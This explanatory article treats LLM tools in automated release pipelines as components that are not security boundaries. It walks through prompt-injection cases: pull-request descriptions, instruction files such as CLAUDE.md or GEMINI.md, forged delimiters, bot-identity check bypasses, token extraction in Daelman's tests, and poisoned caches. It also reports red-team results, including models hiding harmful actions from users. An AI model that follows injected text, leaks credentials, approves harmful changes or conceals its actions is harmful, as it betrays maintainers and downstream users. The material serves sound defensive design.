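# Using an LLM tool that is not a security boundary in an automated software release pipeline

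## What a release pipeline does and what a security boundary is

A release pipeline is the set of automated jobs that build, test, sign and publish a new version of a program. Until a few years ago, these pipelines ran only ordinary code that the program's maintainers had written or chosen. Some now also contain an LLM tool, a component that sends text to a large language model (LLM), usually run by an outside company, and uses or passes on the answer. Much of that text comes from strangers. Nobody can guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in it, so whoever installs or approves the tool needs to know what would happen to a release if the model did.

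For example, the maintainers of a small open-source library at version 2.4.1 might add an LLM tool to their release pipeline. The tool reads the pull requests merged since the last release, drafts the release notes (the summary of changes that users see) and proposes the next version number. This may be one of the most harmless jobs to give a language model, depending on where in the pipeline the tool runs and how its output is used.

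### From merged change to published package

A pull request is a proposed change to the code, with a title and a description. On a public project, almost anyone can open one. A maintainer reviews the change and, if it is good, merges it into the default branch, the main line of the code from which releases usually come. In some projects the merge starts the pipeline, while others run it on a schedule or have a maintainer start it manually.

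The pipeline fetches the source code and the outside libraries it depends on, builds a package and runs the project's tests. If the tests pass, the new version needs a number and release notes. The pipeline then attaches a cryptographic signature that lets anyone check that the package came from the holder of a certain key and has not changed since it was signed. A package that an attacker altered during the build still gets a valid signature, because the signature carries no information about what happened before signing. Finally, the pipeline uploads the package to a registry, a public store such as npm (for JavaScript), and other people's computers download it, often automatically.

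Uploading has traditionally required a long-lived credential somewhere in the pipeline, and attackers look for these credentials. GitHub now recommends trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from an authorised pipeline without such a credential. Since May 2026 npm has also offered staged publishing, in which a new version is published only after someone approves it with a second login factor.

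The version number affects which programs receive a release automatically. Under the common convention of semantic versioning, it has three parts. If the library's next release only fixes bugs, it is a patch release, 2.4.2. If it adds features without breaking existing uses, it is a minor release, 2.5.0. If it can break programs built on the library, it is a major release, 3.0.0. Many of those programs automatically accept any later 2.x version but not 3.0.0. A breaking change released as 2.4.2 therefore reaches them without anyone choosing it, while an urgent security fix released as 3.0.0 does not reach them.

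### Jobs, runners, tokens and caches

A project that uses GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code host GitHub, describes its pipeline in workflow files stored in the repository with its code. According to GitHub's documentation, a workflow consists of one or more jobs, and each job is a list of steps. A step runs either a script or an action, a reusable component that often comes from outside the project. Each job runs on its own machine, called a runner, which is either a fresh virtual machine from GitHub or a computer that the project operates. Jobs run in parallel unless one declares that it depends on another. The steps of a job share a runner and normally run in order, and each can pass files to later ones.

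Steps in the same job share a runner, so each step can read what earlier steps left on the disk and alter what later steps will use. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a March 2026 article on the company's layered protections for agents, states that by default "everything in an action runs in the same trust domain", with credentials in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. This is convenient for ordinary scripts. But if the library's maintainers add the release-notes tool as a step in the job that signs and uploads, and the tool can run commands, nothing stops it from reaching the signing key. Separate jobs would have separate runners, each holding only the credentials that the maintainers gave it.

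At the start of every job, GitHub creates a token, a digital credential that lets the job act on the repository. According to GitHub, the token works only for that repository and expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. Maintainers can also store secrets with the code host, such as a registry password, a signing key or the key to the LLM service, and name them in the jobs that need them. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that an attacker who controls a runner can automate the theft and use of a token within fractions of a second, so the token's short life offers limited protection. The attacker can then change the repository, including its releases, unless the maintainers have restricted what the token permits.

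Separate jobs still have a less visible connection through the cache, which stores files, typically downloaded dependencies, that later runs can restore to save time. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, a run can restore caches from its own branch and from the default branch, but a cache created by an ordinary pull-request run can be restored only by runs of that pull request. Any file in the default branch's cache can therefore end up in any later run, including a release.

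Until June 2026, GitHub let even runs that outsiders could start, for instance by commenting on an issue, write to that shared cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that such runs can now restore from the default branch's cache but no longer save to it. Runs that start from a push keep full access, and a merge into the default branch produces a push, so the restriction does not apply if the library's tool runs on that push. The rule depends on who can start the run, and here a maintainer started it by merging, although a stranger may have written the pull request's entire description.

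### Where language models now sit

For *GHAgentCI* (2026), Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues searched nearly 197,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 for workflows that involve coding agents. They found that 6,345 repositories, or about 3%, had such a workflow at some point in their history. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old. Of the 9,265 such workflows still in place, they inferred that 38.4% review code, 34.4% triage (sort and label incoming issues, for example) and 5.7% implement changes, though these task labels are rough. The search also excluded general-purpose AI actions, so pipelines with any sort of LLM tool are probably more common than 3%.

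Developers also use agents for release work. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) studied files for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system in which developers describe a recurring task in plain English and an agent carries it out. Of 288 files that they labelled by hand, 29.9% required an update to the repository, such as a commit, a merge or a change to a release. One of their examples, from the OpenMS project, closely resembles the library's tool. An agent looks for noteworthy code changes from the past seven days that are missing from the changelog and opens a pull request to add them.

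Some tools draft whole release notes. *SmartNote* (2025) presents one that draws on code, commits and pull requests and scores each commit for significance. A tool that has sorted the changes into fixes, features and breakages can also propose a version number with little extra work. In *ReleaseEval*, Meng, Ren and Visser (2025) tested language models on a benchmark of 94,987 release notes and found that they consistently outperformed older methods, but still struggled when they had to work from the changed lines of code. Newer models may well do better. To the extent that the weakness persists, it gives builders of such tools a reason to rely on commit messages and descriptions, which contributors write.

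A tool's design matters as much as its task. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) distinguishes a plain model call, which takes text in and gives text out, from an agent, which also reads from further sources and triggers activities with side effects, such as running commands or editing files. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,033 supposedly AI-assisted actions into 572 plain model calls, 160 agents and 301 that used no language model. Agents are used more than their number suggests. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code action, appeared in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows they collected.

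The library's maintainers could build their tool as a plain call or as an agent. A plain call would receive the text of the pull requests and return a draft and a number, and ordinary code would do the rest. An agent might explore the repository by itself and write the release notes file directly. The plain call is much easier to contain, but later steps still use its output. Wang and colleagues describe an issue-labelling workflow in the repository of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, in which the title and body of an issue went into the prompt and a later job applied whatever labels the model returned. Whoever wrote the issue could therefore influence what the later job did without changing its code.

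### What counts as a security boundary

In its published criteria for deciding which Windows flaws get a security update, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a "logical separation" between the code and data of domains that the system trusts to different degrees. The standard example is the separation between the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the programs that users run. An ordinary program must not be able to read or alter the kernel's data. If a flaw allows this and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a fix. In practice, then, a security boundary is a separation that its makers intend to hold against an attacker, and they treat its failure as a vulnerability.

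Many useful protections do not meet that standard. The most familiar is probably User Account Control, the Windows dialog that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft classes it as a "defense-in-depth" feature, which may have limitations by design, and does not by default issue security updates when someone finds a way around it. In *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, Holdsworth (2024) introduced a stricter successor and wrote that, unlike User Account Control, it was a security boundary, with a promise to fix reported security bugs. Release pipelines have a similar example that doesn't involve AI. GitHub automatically blanks out secrets that appear in a job's log, which prevents many accidental leaks. But on its *Compromised runners* page, GitHub describes this as "not a true security boundary", because someone who controls the job can disguise a secret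 before printing it.

Microsoft tolerates bypasses of such features because, it argues, a bypass poses no direct risk by itself. The attacker must also defeat a real boundary or get in by some other means, such as tricking a person. This argument works only where a real boundary stands behind the feature. Microsoft's advice on Windows Server Containers, which keep programs apart on a shared kernel, depends on where they are used. It offers them for isolating resources, but tells customers whose tenants may be hostile to one another to use a more strongly isolated kind of container.

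### Why a model cannot be one

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, where one candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate didn't need access to the recruiter's system, only a way to write something that the system would later read.

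David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article in December 2025 because many security professionals assume they have met this problem before, in SQL injection. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a database command by pasting in what a visitor typed, because a malicious visitor can type text that the database executes as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

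A language model has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens (here meaning fragments of words, not credentials) and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is data, train models to prioritise the instructions, or scan for suspicious text. David C accepts that such measures can make an attack harder, but they all add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not enforce. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Better training can make each attack much less likely to succeed, but the model still won't enforce the distinction, and an attacker who can open as many pull requests as he likes can keep trying.

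Putting a warning in the prompt does not create a boundary either. Khelifi and colleagues found that only 9.4% of their labelled files addressed prompt injection in the instructions to the agent. They did not count restrictions in the configuration part of the same files, which is where enforceable limits belong, so the other files were not necessarily unprotected. When Wang and colleagues searched for vulnerable workflows, they did not count warnings in the prompt as a defence, because a warning is part of the same text that the attacker is trying to subvert. An attack can also spread beyond the model. In the unauthorised release of a package of the coding assistant Cline, prompt injection led to a poisoned cache.

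The library's weak point is easy to miss. A contributor submits a sound bug fix with a description partly meant for the model. The maintainer checks the code, finds nothing wrong and merges it. The pipeline then treats the description as if the maintainer had approved it too, and the tool reads it.

David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to use its own privileges on their behalf. The potential damage is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to everything the tool can call. The worst case to plan for is therefore that an attacker chooses everything the tool says and does within its permissions.

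Under that assumption, a component that is not a security boundary can still be used, as long as safety does not depend on it. The library's tool can stay in the pipeline, even though strangers can fool it, if the worst it can produce is an absurd draft that a maintainer deletes. But if it can produce a signed package that nobody approved, the maintainers are relying on the model as a security boundary, even if they never meant to.

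## Deciding what the tool's answer may control

The first decision is what the pipeline may do in response to the tool's answer. Six roles cover most possibilities, ordered roughly from least to most useful to an attacker: drafting text for a person, choosing from a fixed list, objecting to a release, changing code, approving a release and publishing it. The worst-case assumption makes it possible to compare these roles. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a survey of popular AI actions by the security company Wiz, starts from the same assumption.

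### Six roles in the worst case

If the tool drafts text, the attacker can put any words in the draft that a maintainer reads. The maintainer may well approve a fluent draft that leaves out a dangerous change. Drafts can also be wrong without an attacker. If a contributor describes a change as a clean-up but the code removes a function that other programs call, a model that relies on the description will probably report a clean-up. If the pipeline posts the draft before anyone reads it, the tool is publishing text under the project's name.

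If the tool chooses its answer from a fixed list, an attacker who manipulates the tool can choose any answer on that list, so the maintainers should judge the list by the worst outcome any item can trigger. For example, the label "documentation only" is harmless at first but becomes dangerous if someone later configures the pipeline to skip the tests for documentation changes.

If the tool can flag a release to hold it back, an attacker can manipulate it into flagging a good release or failing to flag a bad one. A false alarm delays an update, while a missed bad release leaves the project relying on whatever other checks it has.

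A tool that changes code lets the attacker write part of the program, so it matters who reviews the change. When a developer asks Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to write a pull request in a repository that requires approvals, GitHub does not count that developer's approval, so someone else must approve it. Review also matters for ordinary mistakes. Wiz reported that a Copilot-assisted pull request introduced a critical flaw into a public workflow of the data company Snowflake. GitHub's security scanner missed the flaw, and Wiz's own AI agent found it five days after it went live.

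If an LLM tool can approve changes, an attacker only has to get it to approve a harmful one. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot can now submit an approval that counts toward the number a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. If a repository requires only one approval and merging starts the pipeline, Copilot's approval may be the last decision before a release. Researchers have already manipulated automated reviewers into passing harmful changes, and *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a reviewer's ability to merge did not make its reviews reliable again.

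If the tool can publish, an attacker who manipulates it can put out a release under the project's name. Few maintainers would give a tool this role on purpose, but they can do it by accident, because the role depends on what the tool is able to do, not on what its prompt asks for. In Wiz's comparison of default settings, GitHub's plain model-call action cannot write files, run shell commands or push code, while Anthropic's Claude Code action can write files, run Git commands and push. Maintainers who keep those defaults have given the Claude Code action the power to change code, even if they use it only to draft release notes.

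### Adding a stop or waiving a check

The most important distinction is between a tool that can only block a release and one that can waive a check. Let D mean that the release passes the tests, reviews and approvals the project required before it had the tool, and let M mean that the tool approves the release. The pipeline could require both D and M, or accept either one.

Suppose the ordinary checks miss 5% of bad releases, the tool misses 10% when nobody interferes with it, and their misses are independent. If a release needs approval from both, 0.5% of bad releases get out (0.05 × 0.10). If approval from either is enough, 14.5% get out (0.05 + 0.10 − 0.005). The table also shows what happens when an attacker controls the tool's answer.

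| Rule for releasing | Bad releases that get out, tool left alone | Attacker makes the tool agree | Attacker makes the tool object |
|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| D and M | 0.5% | 5% | 0% |
| D or M | 14.5% | 100% | 5% |

The 5% in the middle row does not depend on the assumed numbers. Every release that passes both checks has passed D, so a manipulated tool can't let out anything that D alone would have stopped. If passing either check is enough, the attacker, who controls M, can get any release through. Even without an attacker, accepting either is worse than using D alone, because a bad release has two chances to pass.

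Independence affects only the benefit. If the tool misses everything that the ordinary checks miss, requiring both still lets out 5%, so the tool adds no benefit.

The guarantee holds only if the tool affects the release solely through its answer. A tool that can alter the package or the test results on a shared runner can change what D means. Both checks must also cover the same version of the code, which is why GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits.

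Few pipelines have an explicit "either" rule. Waivers usually take a milder form, such as skipping human review when the tool rates a change as low-risk. Suppose the tests alone miss 20% of bad releases and a human reviewer misses a quarter of those, so the same 5% get past both. An attacker who controls the rating can avoid human review, and then 20% get out. Whether a waiver is acceptable therefore depends on whether the remaining checks would be good enough without the waived one.

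Dismissing another program's warnings is also a waiver. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best method judged warnings from static analysers (programs that look for bugs without running the code) with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.94 on industrial data. The paper concludes that such methods could replace at least one round of manual review. That may save a lot of work, but the accuracy figure is little evidence of how well the method would handle an attacker who writes code to fool the model.

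### What an added stop can catch

Model reviewers find real defects that people miss. Roman Gushchin, a Linux kernel engineer at Google, introduced one called Sashiko in 2026. According to daily.dev's summary of a report in The Register, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent kernel bugs, all of which had passed human review. Because the figure covers only bugs that existing checks missed, it gives a rough idea of what adding a check that can stop a release contributes. If a tool caught 53% of the 5% of bad releases in the example, about 2.4% would remain. However, the kernel bugs were presumably accidents, and deliberately hidden flaws may be harder to find.

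Anthropic runs its own LLM reviewer on nearly every pull request but leaves approval to people. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the reviewer flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. The report also says that engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect, but Anthropic sells the product, and the figure depends on engineers bothering to mark incorrect findings.

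Laboratory results look even better. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six current models reviewed short Python and Java programs and accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. Farrag reports that in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a similar test on hardware designs, all but one of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. But *RTLReviewBench* found that artificially inserted bugs hid some of the models' misses, and it recommends testing with real defects where possible. For a large program, the Sashiko figure is probably the safer guide.

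### False objections and blocked releases

If every release needs the tool's agreement, an attacker who can make the tool reject a release can hold up any of them, including one that fixes a flaw the attacker is exploiting. Maintainers can limit the damage by letting a named person overrule a rejection after reading it, while keeping the ordinary checks compulsory. The rule then becomes D and (M or a maintainer's override). A manipulated tool can still waste the maintainer's time, but it can't release anything that fails D.

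The tool will also raise false objections when there is no attacker. Farrag's reviewers rejected 10.6% of programs labeled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain and fix the problem. Many of the rejected programs had real defects that the benchmark's tests had missed. With corrected labels, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

If each change has a 5.9% chance of a false objection, independently of the others, a release with twenty changes has a 70% chance of at least one false objection (1 − 0.941^20). It is therefore better to run such a reviewer on each pull request, when its author can still respond, than on the whole release. Letting the reviewer apply its own fixes would move it into the code-changing role. In Farrag's study, 17.5% of the fixes to programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run.

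Kernel developers have argued over this burden. The LWN article *The role of LLMs in patch review* recounts that Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, proposed that authors be required to respond to Sashiko's comments, and that other maintainers objected. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs, and Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this figure counted reviews, so a review with one real bug and several mistaken comments counted as a success. The kernel developer pbonzini (2026) was more positive in *Everyone insane or what?*, reporting that the reviewer had found six things worth changing in one of his patch series and that most developers he had talked to found the false alarms acceptable.

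Much of the effort goes into checking the objections. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) points out that these reviewers report possible bugs without supplying a program that demonstrates them. Asking more models is a poor substitute for such a demonstration. In the research behind *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library was real. A single practical test showed that it did not exist.

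A check meant to stop a release may also fail to do so. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the company's reviewer always ends with a "neutral" result, even if it crashes or times out, so that it never blocks a merge. GitHub treats a neutral result as a success for the checks that depend on it. Maintainers who want serious findings to block a release need their own code to read the number of those findings and treat a missing number as an objection. A failure of the model service will then hold up releases until someone overrules the objection.

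### A model that replaces human review

The best evidence in favour of a waiver comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that can merge some changes without human review. A change written by an AI agent must pass three layers. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and unapproved sources, a separate machine-learning model scores the risk that the change will cause an incident, and a language model reads the code. The change passes the last layer only if the language model puts everything in it into safe categories, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the change fails any layer, it goes to a person.

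RADAR handles up to 25,000 changes a day. It has reviewed more than 535,000 and merged more than 331,000 of them. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects the changes that are least likely to cause trouble, so both rates would probably be lower even if the language model contributed nothing. Adams and colleagues say that their comparison is not causal.

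The results also don't show how well RADAR would withstand an attacker. In the worst case, the attacker controls both the model's verdict and its confidence score, leaving Meta with only the rules, the risk score and the automated tests. That may be acceptable for low-risk changes inside one company. But the rules exclude open-source code, so the small library in the running example would not qualify.

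### Relaxed checks

The comparison between D and M assumes that D stays the same after the maintainers install the tool. But people may review less carefully because they expect the tool to catch mistakes. Suppose the ordinary checks come to miss 15% of bad releases instead of 5%. With a tool that misses 10%, only 1.5% get out, down from 5% before the tool, so the project's own records would show an improvement. But if an attacker makes the tool approve a bad release, it has a 15% chance of getting out, three times what it was before.

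Companies sometimes relax release restrictions deliberately. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that used to forbid all code changes during major revenue events such as the holiday season, but now uses a more flexible risk management system that lets some through. At Meta, Adams and colleagues widened the range of eligible changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and saw no rise in incidents or reverts. Both decisions may have been sensible, since delays also do harm, but replacing a ban on all changes with a more flexible system may make releases depend on a model's judgement.

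To guard against relaxing the ordinary checks without noticing, maintainers can write them down before installing the tool and make them compulsory in the pipeline's settings. Before a release, they can ask whether they would still release if the tool were switched off.

### The roles of the release-notes tool

The library's tool gives two answers with different roles. One is the release notes, which are a draft as long as a maintainer checks them against the list of merged changes before they go out.

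The version number can be 2.4.2, 2.5.0 or 3.0.0. Too high a number can keep a security fix from the programs that need it, so the tool can do harm even if it is allowed only to raise the number, never to lower it.

The version number can also determine whether a maintainer has to approve the release. Many projects would find it natural to publish patch releases automatically and have a maintainer approve major ones. With that arrangement, an answer of "patch" from the tool is enough to publish a release without a maintainer's approval. The library's maintainers should therefore require the same checks for patch, minor and major releases.

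They can reduce the tool's role further by having a maintainer choose the number first and pausing the pipeline if the tool's proposal differs. The maintainer then rechecks the number and either changes or confirms it. This could catch an honest mistake, such as overlooking a removed function that a contributor's description mentions. An attacker could cause a needless pause or prevent a useful one, but could not set the number.

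## Tracing who can write the text the tool reads

An attacker can manipulate the tool's answers only through text the model reads, so before the library's maintainers install the tool, they need a list of everything it reads and everyone who could have written that text.

### Listing the inputs

Maintainers can start with the prompt template, the fixed wording with gaps that the pipeline fills in at each run. They list what goes into each gap and, if the tool is an agent, everything it can fetch. For each text, they then ask who can write it, who can edit it before the tool reads it, and whether someone copied it from elsewhere. The text is only as trustworthy as the least trusted of these people, so it is untrusted if any of them lacks the right to change the released code.

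Daelman's *PromptPwnd* lists issue titles, pull-request descriptions and commit messages among the texts that workflows paste straight into prompts. Leaving these texts out of the prompt does not help if the agent can look them up. Daelman tested Anthropic's Claude Code action with a setting that lets anyone start it, and could almost always extract a privileged token, even when Claude had fetched an outsider's text with its own tools.

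| Text | Who can write it | Route that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Issue titles and descriptions | Anyone with an account | An agent looks up the issue that a pull request fixes |
| Pull-request titles and descriptions | Whoever opened the pull request | The author can edit them after the merge |
| Comments and reviews | Anyone, on most public projects | A stranger's comment sits in the same thread as the maintainers' comments |
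| Commit messages | The contributor | They stay in the project's history after the merge |
| Branch names | The contributor | GitHub's default merge message includes the branch name |
| Dependency changelogs | The dependency's maintainers and anyone they quote | Update bots paste them into pull requests |
| Web pages | The page's owner and often its commenters | An agent follows a link |
| Code, code comments and test output | The contributor | New code can print text into a log that the tool reads |
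| Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md | Anyone who can change the version of the code that the job checks out | The agent loads them even if the prompt never mentions them |

Dependency changelogs show how many people can write text the tool reads. When Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, proposes an update to a library, it copies the dependency's release notes into the pull request. If the dependency's maintainers also draft their notes with an LLM tool, a stranger's pull request to that project may influence the draft. Text the stranger influenced can then reach the library's LLM tool in a pull request opened by a familiar bot.

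### Text that survives a merge

Limiting the library's tool to merged pull requests still exposes it to outsiders' text, because the maintainer's approval covers the code and not the description. A tool that reads only the default branch's history also reads outsiders' text, because much of the contributor's wording ends up there. An ordinary merge keeps the contributor's commit messages, and if the maintainer squashes the commits into one, GitHub by default builds the new message from the contributor's title or messages.

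The description may not be the one the maintainer saw, because its author can change it between the merge and the release, which may be weeks apart. To deal with a similar problem, Anthropic's Claude Code action now ignores issues and comments edited after the event that started it, according to *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026). That rule would not protect the library if its pipeline runs on a monthly schedule, because it would still allow edits made between the merge and the start of the run. The maintainers could instead save each title and description at merge time and give the tool only the saved copy.

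They could also stop using contributors' descriptions altogether. The maintainer who merges a pull request would write one line about it and label it as a fix, a feature or a breaking change, and the tool would turn those lines into readable notes. This takes perhaps a minute per change and removes the easiest route for an attacker. It also makes the tool less necessary, since ordinary code can work out the version number from the labels.

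### Instruction files

Coding agents look for files with particular names in the directory where they start. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, and several other agents read AGENTS.md. Developers use these files to explain how to build the project, which style to follow or which directories to leave alone. The agent puts the files' content into the model's context as standing guidance, usually before it reads the task.

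Suppose the library's maintainers also run an agent on open pull requests to preview each one's entry in the release notes. The job checks out the contributor's version of the code, including CLAUDE.md. If the contributor has edited that file, the agent loads the edits as the project's own guidance.

Malicious instructions are more dangerous in an instruction file than in a description. The model receives a description as material to summarise, and a well-trained model has a fair chance of detecting an instruction that doesn't belong there. Instructions do belong in an instruction file, so the attack can work without the model making a mistake. Training a model to ignore commands in third-party material gives little protection when the agent presents that material as coming from the project.

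A model can follow text that only claims to belong to an instruction file. In one of Daelman's tests, on a private copy of the Gemini CLI repository, an issue contained a passage posing as an addition to GEMINI.md. The model followed it and published test credentials in the issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. A contributor who can change the real file can put instructions there directly.

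The remedy is to load instruction files only from the default branch. The job can start the agent in a clean copy of that branch and supply the contributor's changes separately, as text to examine. Some agents also load instruction files from subdirectories, so removing only the top-level one is not enough. Once a maintainer merges a change to an instruction file, every later run will load it, so reviewers should treat it like a change to the pipeline itself, even if it looks like documentation.

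### Who may start the tool

A separate control limits who can start the tool. Without it, a stranger can run the tool whenever they like, on text they choose. If maintainers set a GitHub workflow to respond to new issues or comments, anyone can start it by posting one, and Wiz points out that such runs have access to the repository's secrets. An ordinary run for a pull request from an outsider's fork doesn't have access to those secrets, but a run that uses GitHub's `pull_request_target` variant does.

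The Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action check by default that whoever started the run has write access to the repository. Wiz lists five other AI actions without such a check, including GitHub's model-call action and Google's Gemini action. Workflow authors who use those actions have to add the check themselves.

Both built-in checks let a stranger's app through if maintainers had set the action to admit all automated accounts. With that setting, the code checked only whether the account's name ended in the suffix that GitHub gives to apps. Anyone can register a GitHub app, and an app can open issues on public repositories where nobody has installed it. Naming a single app in the Claude Code action's settings was safer only as long as nobody else could register that name.

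Many projects allowed only runs started by Dependabot, whose name an attacker cannot take. But Wiz showed that an outsider could get Dependabot to act on the outsider's own pull request, and GitHub then recorded Dependabot as the account that had started the run. The check identified Dependabot correctly, but the text the tool read came from the outsider.

After Wiz reported this, OpenAI added a more specific setting for admitting bots and stopped treating Dependabot as trusted. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that the bots a project admits need not have write access.

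RyotaK found a worse version of the flaw in the Claude Code action. In the mode that runs a prepared prompt automatically, any app passed the check, even if the maintainers had not relaxed any setting. Anthropic's own repository for the action used such a workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in January 2026, four days after the report, by refusing apps by default. RyotaK also found that Anthropic's published example of an issue-sorting workflow let anyone start it and many projects had inherited the weakness.

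A sound check queries the code host for the account's current permissions in the repository. For actions without a built-in check, Wiz recommends testing whether the author of a comment is an owner, member or collaborator. This is much better than comparing names but looser than requiring write access, because a member of an organisation may not have write access to a particular repository.

Even a perfect check covers only the person who starts the run. A maintainer who asks an agent to look into a stranger's issue passes the check and hands the agent the stranger's text. The same limitation applies to the library's tool whenever a merge starts it.

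### Filters, markers and detectors

Developers can also clean the text before the model reads it. According to Wiz, the Claude Code action strips out HTML comments, invisible characters, image descriptions and other content that a web page does not normally display. This is worth doing because it brings what the model reads closer to what a reviewer sees. But an attacker can write an instruction in plain sentences, and no filter can remove every such sentence without also removing honest descriptions.

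Some precautions against older attacks don't protect an LLM tool. The vulnerable Gemini workflow passed the issue's text through environment variables, which stops a shell from executing it as a command, but Daelman notes that the model still received all of it.

Delimiters are markers that show the model where untrusted text begins and ends. An attacker who knows the marker can fake the ending and continue as if they were the developer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that fake syntax and delimiters were among the most effective strategies against both GPT and Claude models. Using a new random marker for each run makes the ending hard to forge, but an attacker can still ask the model to disregard the marker.

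A detector is a separate program, often another model, that scans text for signs of an injection. It can catch familiar attacks with little effort, but published detection rates usually come from attacks that were not written to evade the detector. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on twelve popular defences of various kinds. Attackers who could adjust their wording to each defence raised their success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%.

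A description can also make release notes misleading without containing an instruction, for example by calling a breaking change a clean-up. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on models that write compliance documents. Attempts to override the instructions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, worked 30% of the time, while attempts to falsify the document worked every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did far better, with attacks succeeding 10.7% of the time on average across all types. It resisted every override, and three other types succeeded 5% of the time or less, so at least one remaining type must have worked much more often. A detector that looks for commands would probably miss a plain lie, so comparing the description with the code is a better defence.

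### How well models now resist

Training the model itself has achieved more than any of these additions. The best public baseline comes from a competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over about three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some scenarios, coding agents read hostile text in comments, configuration files and pull-request descriptions. Coding had the lowest overall success rate, at 2.5%.

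These figures overstate the danger in some ways, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers would have to find out. But they are also too low for a release pipeline in one respect. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model also hid it in its final reply to the user, and an attacker has little need for that if nobody reads the reply before the next job uses it. Counting attempts whether or not the model hid the harmful action, Gemini 2.5 Pro took it about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official rate.

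Those models are now old, and the competition has become a regular event, with rounds up to August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models resist attacks considerably better. The Decoder reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. For coding, attackers who adapt succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card (the developer's own report on a model's tests).

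OpenAI publishes separate figures for direct attacks, which arrive in the conversation, and indirect attacks, which arrive in outside material. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. Attacks in strangers' pull requests are indirect, so maintainers whose agent reads them should plan around the indirect failure rate, which was nearly 3% on OpenAI's test.

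Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1 included the product's fallback behaviour, in which a classifier can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. The results therefore apply to the two models and the classifier together. A pipeline that calls a model with different safeguards may get different results.

### What repeated attempts do to a small percentage

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

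1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but with 1,000 attempts it is 63% again. Better training therefore increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the reduction in the success rate.

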